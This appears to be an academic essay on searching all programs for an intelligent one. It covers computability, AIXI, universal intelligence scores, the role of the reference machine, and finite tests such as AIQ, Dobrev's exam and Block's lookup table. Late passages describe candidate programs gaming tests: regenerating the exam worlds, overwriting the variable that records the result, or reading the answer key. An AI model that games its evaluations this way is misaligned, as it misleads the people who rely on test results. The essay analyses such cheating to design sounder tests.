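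For six states, the value is greater than a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. For 748 states, the value cannot be proved in ZF, a standard system of axioms for mathematics, if ZF is consistent. One machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in ZF and halts only if it finds one. A proof of the value of $S(748)$ in ZF would therefore allow ZF to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZF is consistent.

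An intelligent program could begin with one of these delays. If $q$ runs the six-state record holder before it runs $e$, it will do nothing of interest for more steps than an observer would be likely to allow. Stopping too early would make the search miss some intelligent programs but not accept unintelligent ones, so a programmer who needs only one success might not mind. Calude and Stay's finding that programs rarely halt late also suggests that the search would miss few programs, at least among those whose only problem is a slow start.

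### Limits on time, tests and length

Perhaps a program that takes so long shouldn't count as intelligent. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) uses this idea against Alfonseca and colleagues. Fox suggests that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question.

Rice's theorem applies only to what Fox calls *semantic* traits. If a machine has a semantic trait, so does every other machine that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The number of states in a machine is not a semantic trait, and you can decide it by counting. Speed isn't semantic either, because you can slow any program down with useless loops without changing its answers. Fox conjectures that every intelligent machine finishes within some computable time limit that depends on the length of the input. If that is true, intelligence isn't a semantic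 trait, and you can't prove it undecidable from Rice's theorem alone. In Fox's view, no one can prove whether it is decidable without a fuller definition of intelligence.

Fox is right about the scope of the theorem, but a time limit alone doesn't make intelligence decidable. Suppose $e$ answers every question quickly and well. For any program $p$, we can write a new program that receives a question and runs $p$ for as many steps as the question has characters. If $p$ is still running after that, the new program gives the same answer as $e$. Otherwise, it answers with nonsense. The new program is only slightly slower than $e$. If $p$ never halts, all the new program's answers are good. If $p$ halts after a million steps, the new program answers every question of a million characters or more with nonsense. To decide whether the new program is intelligent, we would again have to know whether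 $p$ halts.

This argument works only if an intelligent program must cope with questions of any length. If only questions of up to a thousand characters count, there are finitely many and we can try them all. The argument for a time limit also seems weaker on a fast computer, where an answer that takes $10^{50}$ steps arrives at once.

The whole search becomes decidable if a programmer limits the running time, the number of tests and the length of the programs. For example, running every string of up to 1,000 bits on a million tests, with $10^{20}$ steps allowed for each test, takes at most about $2 \times 10^{327}$ steps. No physical computer could perform that many, but the number is finite, so a computer with unlimited speed would finish immediately.

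Each limit serves a different purpose. Without a limit on time, the search may get stuck on a program that never answers. Without a limit on the number of tests, a program that has passed every test so far may fail a later one. Without a limit on length, every program still gets a verdict, but the list of programs never ends. Limiting length alone isn't enough. There are only finitely many five-state machines, so a correct list of which ones halt had to exist, but it still took decades to work out.

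### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Leike and Hutter worked out where the best-known theoretical ideals of prediction and action belong in the arithmetical hierarchy. A fast computer can confirm that the universal prior $M(x)$ exceeds a given number, because the running total eventually passes that number. But it can't compute $M(x)$ to a guaranteed accuracy.

Leike and Hutter prove this by assuming that $M$ is computable and deriving a contradiction. They construct a sequence in which each digit has a probability of at most one half under $M$, given the digits before it. The first $t$ digits therefore have a probability of at most $2^{-t}$, which approaches zero as $t$ grows. But if $M$ were computable, a program of fixed length could print this sequence, and that program's weight would keep the probability above a fixed positive number. Both can't be true, so $M$ is not computable.

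Predictions are slightly harder to compute than the prior itself. The chance that $y$ follows $x$ is $M(xy)/M(x)$. As more programs produce output, the estimates of $M(xy)$ and $M(x)$ both grow, so the estimate of the fraction can rise or fall. It converges to the right value, but nobody can tell from the estimates how close they are. Leike and Hutter call such a quantity *limit computable*. A halting oracle could calculate it to any accuracy.

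Small changes to the definition can make prediction even harder. A program that prints 010101 and then nothing more adds to $M(010101)$, even though it predicts no next digit. We could leave out all programs whose output ends, but then we would have to know which programs print for ever. The claim that a program prints for ever has the same form as "passes every test", because it means that for every length, there is a time at which the output is longer. Leike and Hutter show that, on some reference machines, the resulting version of the prior is not even limit computable.

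AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, uses a similar prior over environments and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) identify two sources of difficulty in *On the Computability of AIXI*. First, when two actions have exactly the same value, either would do, but estimates of their values may keep changing order for ever, and no finite calculation shows that they are tied. Second, one common definition of AIXI with an unlimited future assumes that the agent survives for ever, so its calculations depend on which environments never stop producing observations. This version is not limit computable, at least on some reference machines, but a third-level oracle could compute it.

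Both problems can be fixed. If the agent can accept any action whose value is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, ties no longer matter. A different definition of value, which works forward one step at a time, avoids the assumption of survival. With both changes, AIXI becomes limit computable. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise ordinary computers could not approximate it.

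With a halting oracle, you could calculate the actions of an agent of this kind directly, so you would not need to search for it among random programs. But even this version of AIXI is not computable, so no enumeration of programs contains it. If the agent has a fixed lifetime of $m$ interactions, however, only finitely many policies differ during that time, and one of them is optimal. An enumeration of all programs therefore includes one that acts exactly as AIXI would for its whole life, but you cannot tell from this argument which program it is.

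## Scoring a program by its success in every computable environment

To say how close a program comes to AIXI, we need a score. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then translated each part of this definition into mathematics. The result is *universal intelligence*, which gives every policy $\pi$ the score

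$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$ on the reference machine.

### What each part of the formula does

Testers use rewards because a program may not understand instructions, just as trainers use treats because they can't explain a task to a dog. The program's only fixed goal is to collect reward, but each environment has its own rules for earning it. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the program earns a dollar each time it correctly guesses whether two tossed coins will show no heads, one or two. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased enough, a program that counts the heads will eventually find a better guess.

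The formula also needs a way to compare early rewards with late ones. Suppose one policy quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps, the totals are about 90 and 36. After 1,000 steps, they are about 900 and 936. If both policies run forever, both totals are infinite, so we can't use them to decide which policy is better.

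A common solution is to shrink each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, only about the next 20 steps matter much. But any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The coin game would qualify if it paid at most 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards, and $V_\mu^\pi$ always lies between 0 and 1.

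The "wide range of environments" consists of all computable ones that meet this condition. They can involve chance, because only the probabilities have to be computable. Legg and Hutter exclude uncomputable environments because no computer could run them as tests and most would have little structure for a program to learn.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves the weight for every extra bit of complexity, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1. Legg and Hutter justify this choice by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, if a question on an intelligence test is which number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces these four numbers and then 58. When simple environments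 have more weight, policies that predict simple patterns do better on average.

More intelligent programs won't always do better. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time. If you say yes you get the note, and if you say no he keeps it. By the thirteenth round you would surely say yes, but this questioner shoots anyone who accepts the thirteenth note. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the more intelligent answer.

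*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting them. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that Occam's razor favours short answers, whereas the environments are the questions in this exam. Longer questions tend to be harder and arguably deserve more weight. However, he accepts that the weights must eventually approach zero if there are infinitely many environments and the total is finite.

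Hibbard also shows why the score must favour some environments. He considers environments with a fixed, finite number of states, none of which can occur twice, and weights them equally. Every policy then has the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, for example, the cleverest policy and a random one both score 0.5. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is another that gives 0 and is otherwise identical, so past experience gives no information about the future.

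The formula ignores how long a policy takes to compute its actions, so it suits the genie's computer, where running time doesn't matter. Fox's proposed time limit would exclude slow programs, but Legg and Hutter argue that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

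### How Legg and Hutter rank their examples

Legg and Hutter don't calculate any scores. They take a series of simple policies and ask what kinds of environment each could exploit.

A policy that acts at random doesn't exploit any regularity in its environment, but it still gets some reward in environments that reward every policy. Deep Blue is excellent at chess and useless elsewhere, and chess has little weight in the score because its rules are complex. A basic learner records the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best average 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. Legg and Hutter place this learner above both the random policy and Deep Blue, because almost every environment has some regularity it can use. They expect the random policy to score lowest among policies that aren't trying to do badly, which puts it below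 Deep Blue.

The basic learner fails in a very simple environment that gives a reward only when an action differs from the one before, because its table doesn't include its own previous action. A learner that remembers two steps can solve this environment, so it ranks higher.

Both learners do badly in an environment modelled on a playground slide. In step $k$, resting at the bottom earns $2^{-k-4}$, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns $2^{-k}$. Over the first two steps, resting earns about 0.05 in total, while climbing and then sliding earns 0.25. A learner that considers only the next reward will usually rest, while one that adds up the next two will climb and so rank higher still.

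These comparisons are plausible but unproven. A bigger table takes longer to fill, so a learner with a shorter memory may be ahead in the early steps. Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would rank, but they suggest that people may not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

A policy's score is the reward it can expect in an environment drawn at random, where each environment $\mu$ has probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$. (Any probability left over counts as no reward.) AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises this expectation, so it ranks first by construction. Legg and Hutter derived the score from the ordering that Hutter had used to describe AIXI. AIXI's first place is therefore not independent evidence that it is intelligent, or that the score measures intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper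 limit of intelligence in this sense, and says the main difficulty is that neither AIXI nor the score is computable.

No randomly generated program can be AIXI, but some score arbitrarily close to it. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for a version of the score that discounts later rewards. A program only has to copy AIXI until the remaining rewards hardly affect the score, and it can do this using a stored table of actions. Legg and Hutter accept that a high-scoring program may be a gigantic table.

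We can infer less from a low score. Leike and Hutter note that getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest, because inverting the rewards turns a policy that minimises reward into one that maximises it. A chess master who always tried to lose would score very badly at chess. Similarly, a randomly generated program with great abilities and a goal other than maximising reward could score lower than a program that acts at random.

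*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to goals other than reward by letting it assign a value to each possible history of interaction. But to score a random program this way, we would first have to know which histories it prefers.

### Changing the reference machine

Suppose only two environments matter. Environment X has complexity 2 and weight 1/4, while Y has complexity 5 and weight 1/32. Policy A earns 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y. Policy B earns 0.5 in X and 0.9 in Y. Y might have the shorter program on another reference machine, so we also consider the case where the two complexities are swapped.

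| Reference machine | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.228 | 0.153 |
| Complexities swapped | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.053 | 0.241 |

A leads on the original machine and B leads on the other, although both policies behave exactly as before.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that changing the machine can alter complexities by at most the length of an interpreter. But in the example, a difference of only three bits changed each weight by a factor of eight, and an interpreter of 100,000 bits allows a factor of up to $2^{100{,}000}$.

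Hibbard designed a machine to show how bad this can get. He starts with an ordinary universal machine and any environment you like, say a game of chess. The new machine reads programs as follows:

- The one-bit program 1 runs the game of chess.
- Eleven zeros followed by a program $p$ run $p$ on the ordinary machine.
- Any program that starts with between one and ten zeros followed by a 1 never halts.

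Chess now has weight 1/2, and all other environments together have at most 1/2,048, so every policy's score is half of what it earns at chess, plus less than 0.0005. If Deep Blue wins the game, its score is almost the highest any policy can get. The new machine is still universal, and it needs only eleven extra bits to run any program of the old one.

Even on an ordinary machine, a finite number of environments determines nearly the whole score. The weights add up to at most 1, so we can always choose a finite list of environments that leaves all the others with a total weight below, say, 0.001. Hibbard adds that lucky actions in the first steps of simple environments may affect the score more than good decisions in very difficult ones.

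He also explains how another policy can outscore AIXI. We list everything AIXI might do in its first $n$ steps, and use this list to define an environment that gives AIXI no reward and a rival policy the full reward. If the reference machine used for scoring gives this environment half of the total weight, and most of the reward comes early, the rival scores higher. This is possible because AIXI plans with a different reference machine.

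Leike and Hutter go further by choosing the machine that AIXI itself uses. They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and define an environment that behaves normally as long as you follow this policy but gives no further reward once you depart from it. They construct a reference machine that gives this environment a very large share of the weight. An AIXI that plans with this machine will do nothing for as long as it expects even a small reward for doing so, because, by its estimate, any other action would probably end all future reward. It never finds out that it is wrong, because everything it observes while doing nothing is equally likely whether or not other actions would really end the reward.

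A predictor doesn't have this problem because it sees the next digit whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Solomonoff induction therefore makes only a limited number of extra errors when the reference machine changes.

Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI that plans with an unsuitable machine can score as close as you like to the minimum. They also prove that if we keep AIXI the same and change only the scoring machine, we can push AIXI's score below any $\varepsilon > 0$ while another policy scores above $1-\varepsilon$. Finally, they prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", meaning that it depends on the choice of machine.

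Even if the scores fall into two groups with a gap between them, the gap may not separate the intelligent programs from the rest. Leike and Hutter describe a machine on which no policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999, because nearly all the weight goes to an environment in which the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. The gap there separates policies that happen to start with the right action from those that don't.

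### Comparing policies without weights

We could try to avoid the weights. Policy A is clearly better than policy B if it earns at least as much in every environment and more in at least one. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better in this sense. Unfortunately, Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal.

If two policies, A and B, act differently after the same history, each earns more than the other in some computable environment. We can define a computable environment that first produces this history, then pays the full reward for ever if the program does what A would do and nothing if it does what B would do. A earns more than B in this environment, and B earns more if the payments are reversed.

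Together with Hibbard's construction, this implies that for any two such policies A and B that don't act at random, one reference machine ranks A higher and another ranks B higher. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), algorithmic information theorists usually prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. If we applied this rule to the score, we could never call one of these policies more intelligent than another.

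### Are natural machines good enough?

All these counterexamples use machines deliberately designed to cause problems. Legg and Hutter already acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change the ranking, and suggested using only machines with few states and symbols. They expected the choice among such machines to make little difference to highly intelligent programs.

This seems plausible. The ranking in the example above reversed only because A was bad at Y. If A had earned 0.95 there instead of 0.1, it would have led B on both machines. A very capable policy should do well in most environments that any simple machine favours, so there are fewer ways to overturn its lead. But nobody has proved this.

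Legg and Veness (2011) add in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that AIXI would score highly on any machine if it could train on sample environments before the test. That may not be enough for an AIXI that expects disaster whenever it departs from a fixed policy, because it would not experiment during training either. The samples would also have to include the rewards that other actions would have earned.

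Defining a natural machine is also hard. Requiring that it and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter would still allow the machine on which AIXI sticks to a fixed policy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, that machine needs only ten extra bits to run ordinary programs. In the other direction, the interpreter consists mostly of descriptions of an ordinary machine and the policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description. Leike and Hutter also object that this rule just moves the problem, since someone still has to choose the standard machine.

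The physicist Markus Müller tried to do without a standard machine. Leike and Hutter report that he considered how likely each universal machine is to simulate each of the others, with shorter interpreters counting as more likely. You can picture this as a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the machines it visited most often would be the natural ones, but Müller found that no such pattern exists.

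*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) argues that if a class of machines is especially suitable for induction, it can't allow arbitrary weights for hypotheses. Universality alone is therefore not enough, but this condition doesn't identify the right machine.

Another option is to give up neutrality. Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting a minimum and a maximum length. Short environments would then tend to respond smoothly to the tested program's actions, as many things in the physical world do. *Artificiality's First Exam* goes further by using a large language model as the reference machine for a test with sequence puzzles. Simplicity would then presumably depend on the human texts in the model's training data. Like de Vries's proposal to evolve programs with feedback from the real world, these choices make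 recognition easier by favouring minds suited to a world like ours.

### A version that runs on real computers

Legg and Veness turned the score into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test uses random programs as the exam questions. It draws $N$ of them by coin flips, runs each as an environment, and averages the rewards:

$$\text{AIQ}(\pi) = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_N}{N}.$$

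Here $R_1$ is the reward the policy earned in a single trial with the first program, $R_2$ the reward with the second, and so on. Coin flips already produce short programs more often, so the average needs no weights and nobody has to calculate a Kolmogorov complexity.

The environments are programs in BF, a language whose eight commands move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number in a cell, read, write, and begin or end a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth command that writes a random symbol. At each step, the environment reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation.

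They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 computation steps to respond, which left about 90 per cent. They also removed those with no read command or no write command. The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent. From lowest to highest score in the longest trials, which lasted 100,000 steps, they were:

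1. Random, which chooses its actions at random.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), a standard learning algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ), a more general version of Q(0).
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, an approximation to AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

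They had expected this order. They used 10,000 sampled environments per test for all agents except MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many. In shorter trials, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer scored highest because its more complex model takes longer to learn. More planning consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. A longer memory seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight, although the margin of error was too large to be sure.

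To see how much the reference machine matters, Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, reversed the order of reward and observation, and raised the limit on computation. The results were similar each time. These are small changes to a single machine, so we can infer little from them about a very different one. Legg and Veness describe BF as one data point, but they find it encouraging that the first machine they tried gave sensible results.

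Insa-Cabrera and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they tested people and a simple version of Q-learning in environments with three, six or nine states and random transitions between them. The people did no better than the algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect that such patternless environments suit algorithms better than people. If so, a capable agent's rank can depend heavily on the choice of environments, even when nobody chose them to favour a particular agent, although these environments didn't come from a universal machine.

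In some ways, AIQ is what the programmer in the thought experiment needs. It always finishes and, unlike the Turing test, can rank two programs that are both bad. But a search that selected for AIQ would favour programs that do well in small BF environments, and people may not care about those environments or even understand them. Legg and Veness found that programs of fewer than five symbols were not very interesting as environments, while many with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible.

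*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, starts from Legg and Hutter's formula but replaces it with a finite list of weighted tasks, because the original is uncomputable in practice. This avoids the reference machine, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights directly.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) question the separation between program and environment. In their theory, an agent considers whole universes that contain it, and predicts its own actions as well as its observations. This matters when an agent meets a copy of itself, because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will do. Legg and Hutter's formula has no environment in which every policy meets its own copy, because each environment has to be the same for all policies. The embedded theory might also suit Finney's creatures in Tierra better,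 since they are part of the world they act in. But it still uses a Solomonoff prior, so it still needs a reference machine.

### Ranking programs that only list theorems

Samuel Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* considers programs that receive no rewards, perform no actions, and spend eternity listing facts they know. He assumes that everything they list is true and that they eventually list every logical consequence of it.

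Alexander measures these programs by *ordinals*, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes $\omega$, the first infinite ordinal, then $\omega+1$, $\omega+2$ and eventually $\omega\cdot 2$, $\omega^2$ and far larger ones. A computer program can stand for an ordinal. One that stops without printing anything stands for 0, and one that prints only programs that stand for ordinals stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs. A program that prints the program for 0 therefore stands for 1, and one that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on for ever stands for $\omega$.

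Anyone can keep adding 1, but reaching $\omega$ takes some insight, because you have to notice the pattern and write a program that captures all of it. To reach $\omega^2$, you have to do the same with a pattern of patterns. Alexander conjectures that each such leap takes more intelligence than the last. He therefore defines a program's level using notations, which are programs that stand for ordinals. The level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal that has a notation the program knows to be one.

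Each of these programs has a level that some other program can exceed, so there is no top level and no equivalent of AIXI.

This measure avoids the kind of reversal that affects universal intelligence. A program for $\omega$ has a translation in every programming language, and the translation also stands for $\omega$. The translation's length makes no difference, so a long interpreter can't change the ranking.

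But an observer still has to know how to read the output, because Alexander's programs refer to Turing machines by number, and the statement "machine 17 stands for an ordinal" may be true in one numbering and false in another. The measure also applies only to programs that never list a falsehood. To check this, we would have to know which machines stand for ordinals, and none of the oracles in the series described earlier can decide that in general.

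A program can also get a high level without much ability. Suppose a program lists a single true statement, that a certain machine stands for some enormous ordinal, along with its logical consequences. It has a higher level than a program that lists a great deal of mathematics but covers only smaller ordinals. Alexander points out that a program doesn't need to understand what ordinals are to have a level.

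His main theorem complicates a search through random programs. Suppose A and B are programs of this kind, and A knows B's code, knows that everything B lists is true, and knows the basic rule for building notations. Then A has a higher level than B, because A can write a program that prints every notation B will ever list, and it knows that this program stands for an ordinal greater than all of B's. Alexander uses this result to question whether machines could keep designing more intelligent machines, although he notes that two designers might avoid the problem if each kept part of the code secret from the other.

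An observer on the genie's computer has the code of every program. If the observer is also the kind of knower Alexander describes, it can never know that a program with a higher level than its own lists only true statements.

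## Finite tests, and programs that pass them without being intelligent

A programmer who can't test a program in every environment can still give all candidates the same finite exam. With the limits on time, tests and length described earlier, the search always finishes. If another program proposes the candidates, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) also requires a limit on the time for generating each one, since the proposing program might never produce the next. The hard part is writing an exam that only intelligent programs pass.

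### A pass mark for programs

*The IQ of Artificial Intelligence* (Dobrev, 2019) defines artificial intelligence by an exam of this kind. Every candidate program lives one life in each of 1,000 artificial worlds. A life consists of up to 1,000 games, normally of up to 1,000 moves each. A win scores 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. A program's IQ is its average score over all worlds, and any program with an IQ above 0.7 counts as an AI. Dobrev chose 0.7 arbitrarily and would change it if it turned out to be much lower or much higher than a human's IQ.

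The worlds are random Turing machines with 1,000 states, and most are useless as tests. Dobrev therefore lets a random player live one life in each world. He keeps the world only if this player wins at least once, loses at least once, rarely runs out of time and never gets stuck without a legal move. When a candidate program gets stuck, all its remaining games count as losses. Otherwise, a program could keep its average from falling by getting stuck when it was likely to lose.

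The exam doesn't require English or any other prior knowledge. Dobrev objects that the Turing test measures an *educated* intellect. He wants to measure the ability to learn, so the program starts each world from scratch. He also gives late games the same weight as early ones, because the program has had more time to learn by then.

The exam's main weakness is that it always uses the same 1,000 worlds. Dobrev calls a program designed for exactly these worlds a "crammer". It would have a very high IQ in the exam but a low average over all worlds of this type. If a program scores suspiciously well, he would test it on another 1,000 worlds.

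That may not be enough on the genie's computer, because Dobrev picks the worlds with a pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose output only looks random. A crammer could contain the code that generates the worlds, recreate all 1,000, use its observations to narrow down which one it is in, and search for winning moves. It wouldn't have to store the individual worlds, so it could be quite short. If the next 1,000 worlds came from the same generator, the crammer could recreate those too. To catch it, the tester needs to generate the new worlds from real coin flips made after choosing the program.

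Even with fresh questions, no finite exam gives certainty. Maguire, Moser and Maguire, in *A clarification on Turing’s test and its implications for machine intelligence*, prove this for an observer who asks a program finitely many yes-or-no questions and then decides whether it would answer every possible question correctly. If the observer never accepts any program, they wrongly reject one that always answers correctly. If they accept a program, they would also accept another that gives the same answers to the questions they asked but wrongly answers one they didn't ask.

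Maguire and colleagues conclude that we can't decide whether a program is intelligent but can still test it, as we do with students. The questions should be unpredictable, cover many areas and build on one another, so that the easiest way to pass is to master the subject. Ideally, the answers would also be easy to check but hard to find. Whether such problems exist is the open question of P versus NP. But the genie's computer removes this kind of difficulty, because a program running on it can check every possible answer.

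### Problem generators and opponents

Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)*, wants a test that machines can run and judge without people. He uses one program to generate problems and another to check solutions. For example, the generator could multiply two random 200-digit primes and give the candidate only the product. The candidate would have to find the primes, and the checker would multiply its answers to see if they give that product. Neither the generator nor the checker needs to be able to factor large numbers. This partly solves the win-condition problem from the LessWrong discussion, where the searcher already needed to have the correct answers.

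Smith argues that there can be a single scale of intelligence even though a program may be good at one type of problem and bad at another. He constructs an algorithm that is, in the long run, competitive with every other program on all types of problem at once. He admits that the obvious versions are far too inefficient to be useful in practice. This inefficiency does not matter on an infinitely fast computer, but the test also becomes less informative. With no limit on the number of steps, a program that contains the checker can pass by trying every answer until the checker accepts one. Such a program needs only a few lines of code besides the checker.

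In *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues use other programs as the problems. They draw a Turing machine A at random, with simple machines more likely. A and the candidate B receive the same random questions, and B sees A's answer after each one. B's score is the share of its answers that match A's. To do well, B has to work out A's rule from A's answers.

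Many random machines are too easy to imitate because they always print the same thing. Others are hard to imitate even though they aren't intelligent. For example, a machine with a long list of random answers would defeat any imitator that hadn't seen the list. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also consider a competitive version called matching pennies. Players A and B each choose heads or tails. B wins if the choices match, and otherwise A wins. B has to predict an opponent that is trying to be unpredictable, so the game's difficulty comes almost entirely from the opponent.

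Coin flips rarely produce a good opponent, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues repeat the test in rounds:

1. Draw opponents from a distribution that favours simple machines.
2. Test a large number of programs against them.
3. Change the distribution so that programs with high scores are more likely to be opponents.
4. Go back to step 2.

The opponents should improve from round to round without any human judge. The exact version is uncomputable, and even rough approximations would take far too long on a real computer, so the suggested alternative is a rating system like the one for chess players. The ratings may be inconsistent, since a low-rated program might imitate a high-rated one better than the high-rated one imitates it.

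With limits on length and running time, the genie's computer could finish each round immediately. But the rounds would select for skill at imitation or at matching pennies, and the winners might not be able to do anything else.

### Ranking programs by whom they can fool

Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, proposes an experiment that compares any two types of agent without fixed questions. Agent B learns that it will talk either to another copy of B or to an agent of type A, with equal probability. If the other party is A, it has instructions to pretend to be B. At the end of the conversation, B has to guess which it was. A ranks at least as high as B if B does hardly better than chance:

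$$A \ge_\varepsilon B \quad\text{if}\quad \Pr(B \text{ guesses correctly}) \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon.$$

For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and B guesses correctly 53 per cent of the time, A ranks at least as high as B. If A can also recognise B when they swap roles, A ranks strictly higher. The idea is that A must be able to do everything B can, at least as far as B can tell.

The test has no answer key that could leak into an agent's training data, and it gets harder as agents learn to question each other better. Mitropolsky was planning experiments with current AI models but hadn't yet reported results.

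In a useful ranking, if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A should rank at least as high as C. Mitropolsky proves this only for a special class of agents, and only informally. These agents can question fresh copies of themselves, and they sometimes ask each other to imitate a third agent, in a way that doesn't depend on the earlier conversation.

Mitropolsky also says that any two agents are comparable, but this doesn't follow from his definition. Suppose B is a simple program that recognises other copies of itself by asking for a 100-digit password stored in each copy. A is a brilliant program that doesn't have the password. A can't pass for B without the password, and B can't pass for A because it can't hold a conversation, so neither ranks at least as high as the other. Mitropolsky mentions a possible version in which the imitator can first question another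 copy of B, which might reveal the password. But B could instead store a billion challenges with a random reply to each, and A would learn only the replies it had time to ask for.

Another problem is that the experiment starts with instructions, and most random programs wouldn't understand any. A program that ignores the conversation can't guess better than chance, so every other program ranks at least as high, which seems right. But an intelligent program that doesn't understand the instructions would rank just as low.

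### The shortest, fastest program that passes

Another proposal for an infinitely fast computer is to write a set of test cases, run every program of up to, say, 100 megabytes, and return the shortest, fastest one that passes them all. Preferring short programs should exclude tables that store the right answers, and preferring fast ones should exclude programs that are useful only on an infinitely fast computer.

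The shortest program may not be the fastest, so the search needs a way to weigh length against speed. The computer scientist Leonid Levin's rule adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes, and the program with the lowest total is chosen. Doubling a program's speed therefore offsets one extra bit of length. For example, a 1,000-bit program that takes $2^{200}$ steps has a total of 1,200, so a 1,150-bit program that takes $2^{30}$ steps is chosen over it, with a total of 1,180.

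Some candidates may pass by corrupting the test. In Python or C, a program might be able to overwrite the variable that records its result, or read the answer key from memory. This could take a line or two of code, far less than a program would need to work out the answers, so a search for the shortest passing program would return one that cheats.

A more restrictive language, such as Haskell, gives programs fewer opportunities to interfere with the test, but a search through all programs will find any exploitable bug in its compiler. It is safer to simulate a bare Turing machine that can change only its own tape, and then to check the winner with a second, independently written simulator. This prevents cheating by interference, but a program can still give all the right answers to an exam by looking them up.

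### Block's lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block argued that a program could pass the Turing test without being intelligent, by looking up its replies in a stored list of conversations. A judge can type only finitely many conversations in an hour. In Block's thought experiment, programmers list them all and keep those in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line, until the hour is over. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes Block's argument at length before trying to refute it.

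Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. In his view, behaviour is intelligent only if the right kind of information processing produces it, so passing the Turing test can't be sufficient for intelligence.

The argument needs a time limit, because a table for conversations of any length would be infinite. McDermott adds that the judges mustn't compare their conversations, or they might notice that the same table governs all of them.

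He also estimates the size of the table. With 95 characters to choose from, a judge can type about $7.3 \times 10^{988}$ different messages of 500 characters. Most of these are gibberish. If the judge has to use mainly the 10,000 most common words, with a few invented words and some punctuation, there are still about $3.3 \times 10^{367}$ possible messages. With 50 messages from the judge, the table needs about $(10^{367})^{50}$, or $10^{18{,}350}$, entries. (McDermott gives the result as $10^{17{,}500}$, apparently because of a slip in the arithmetic.)

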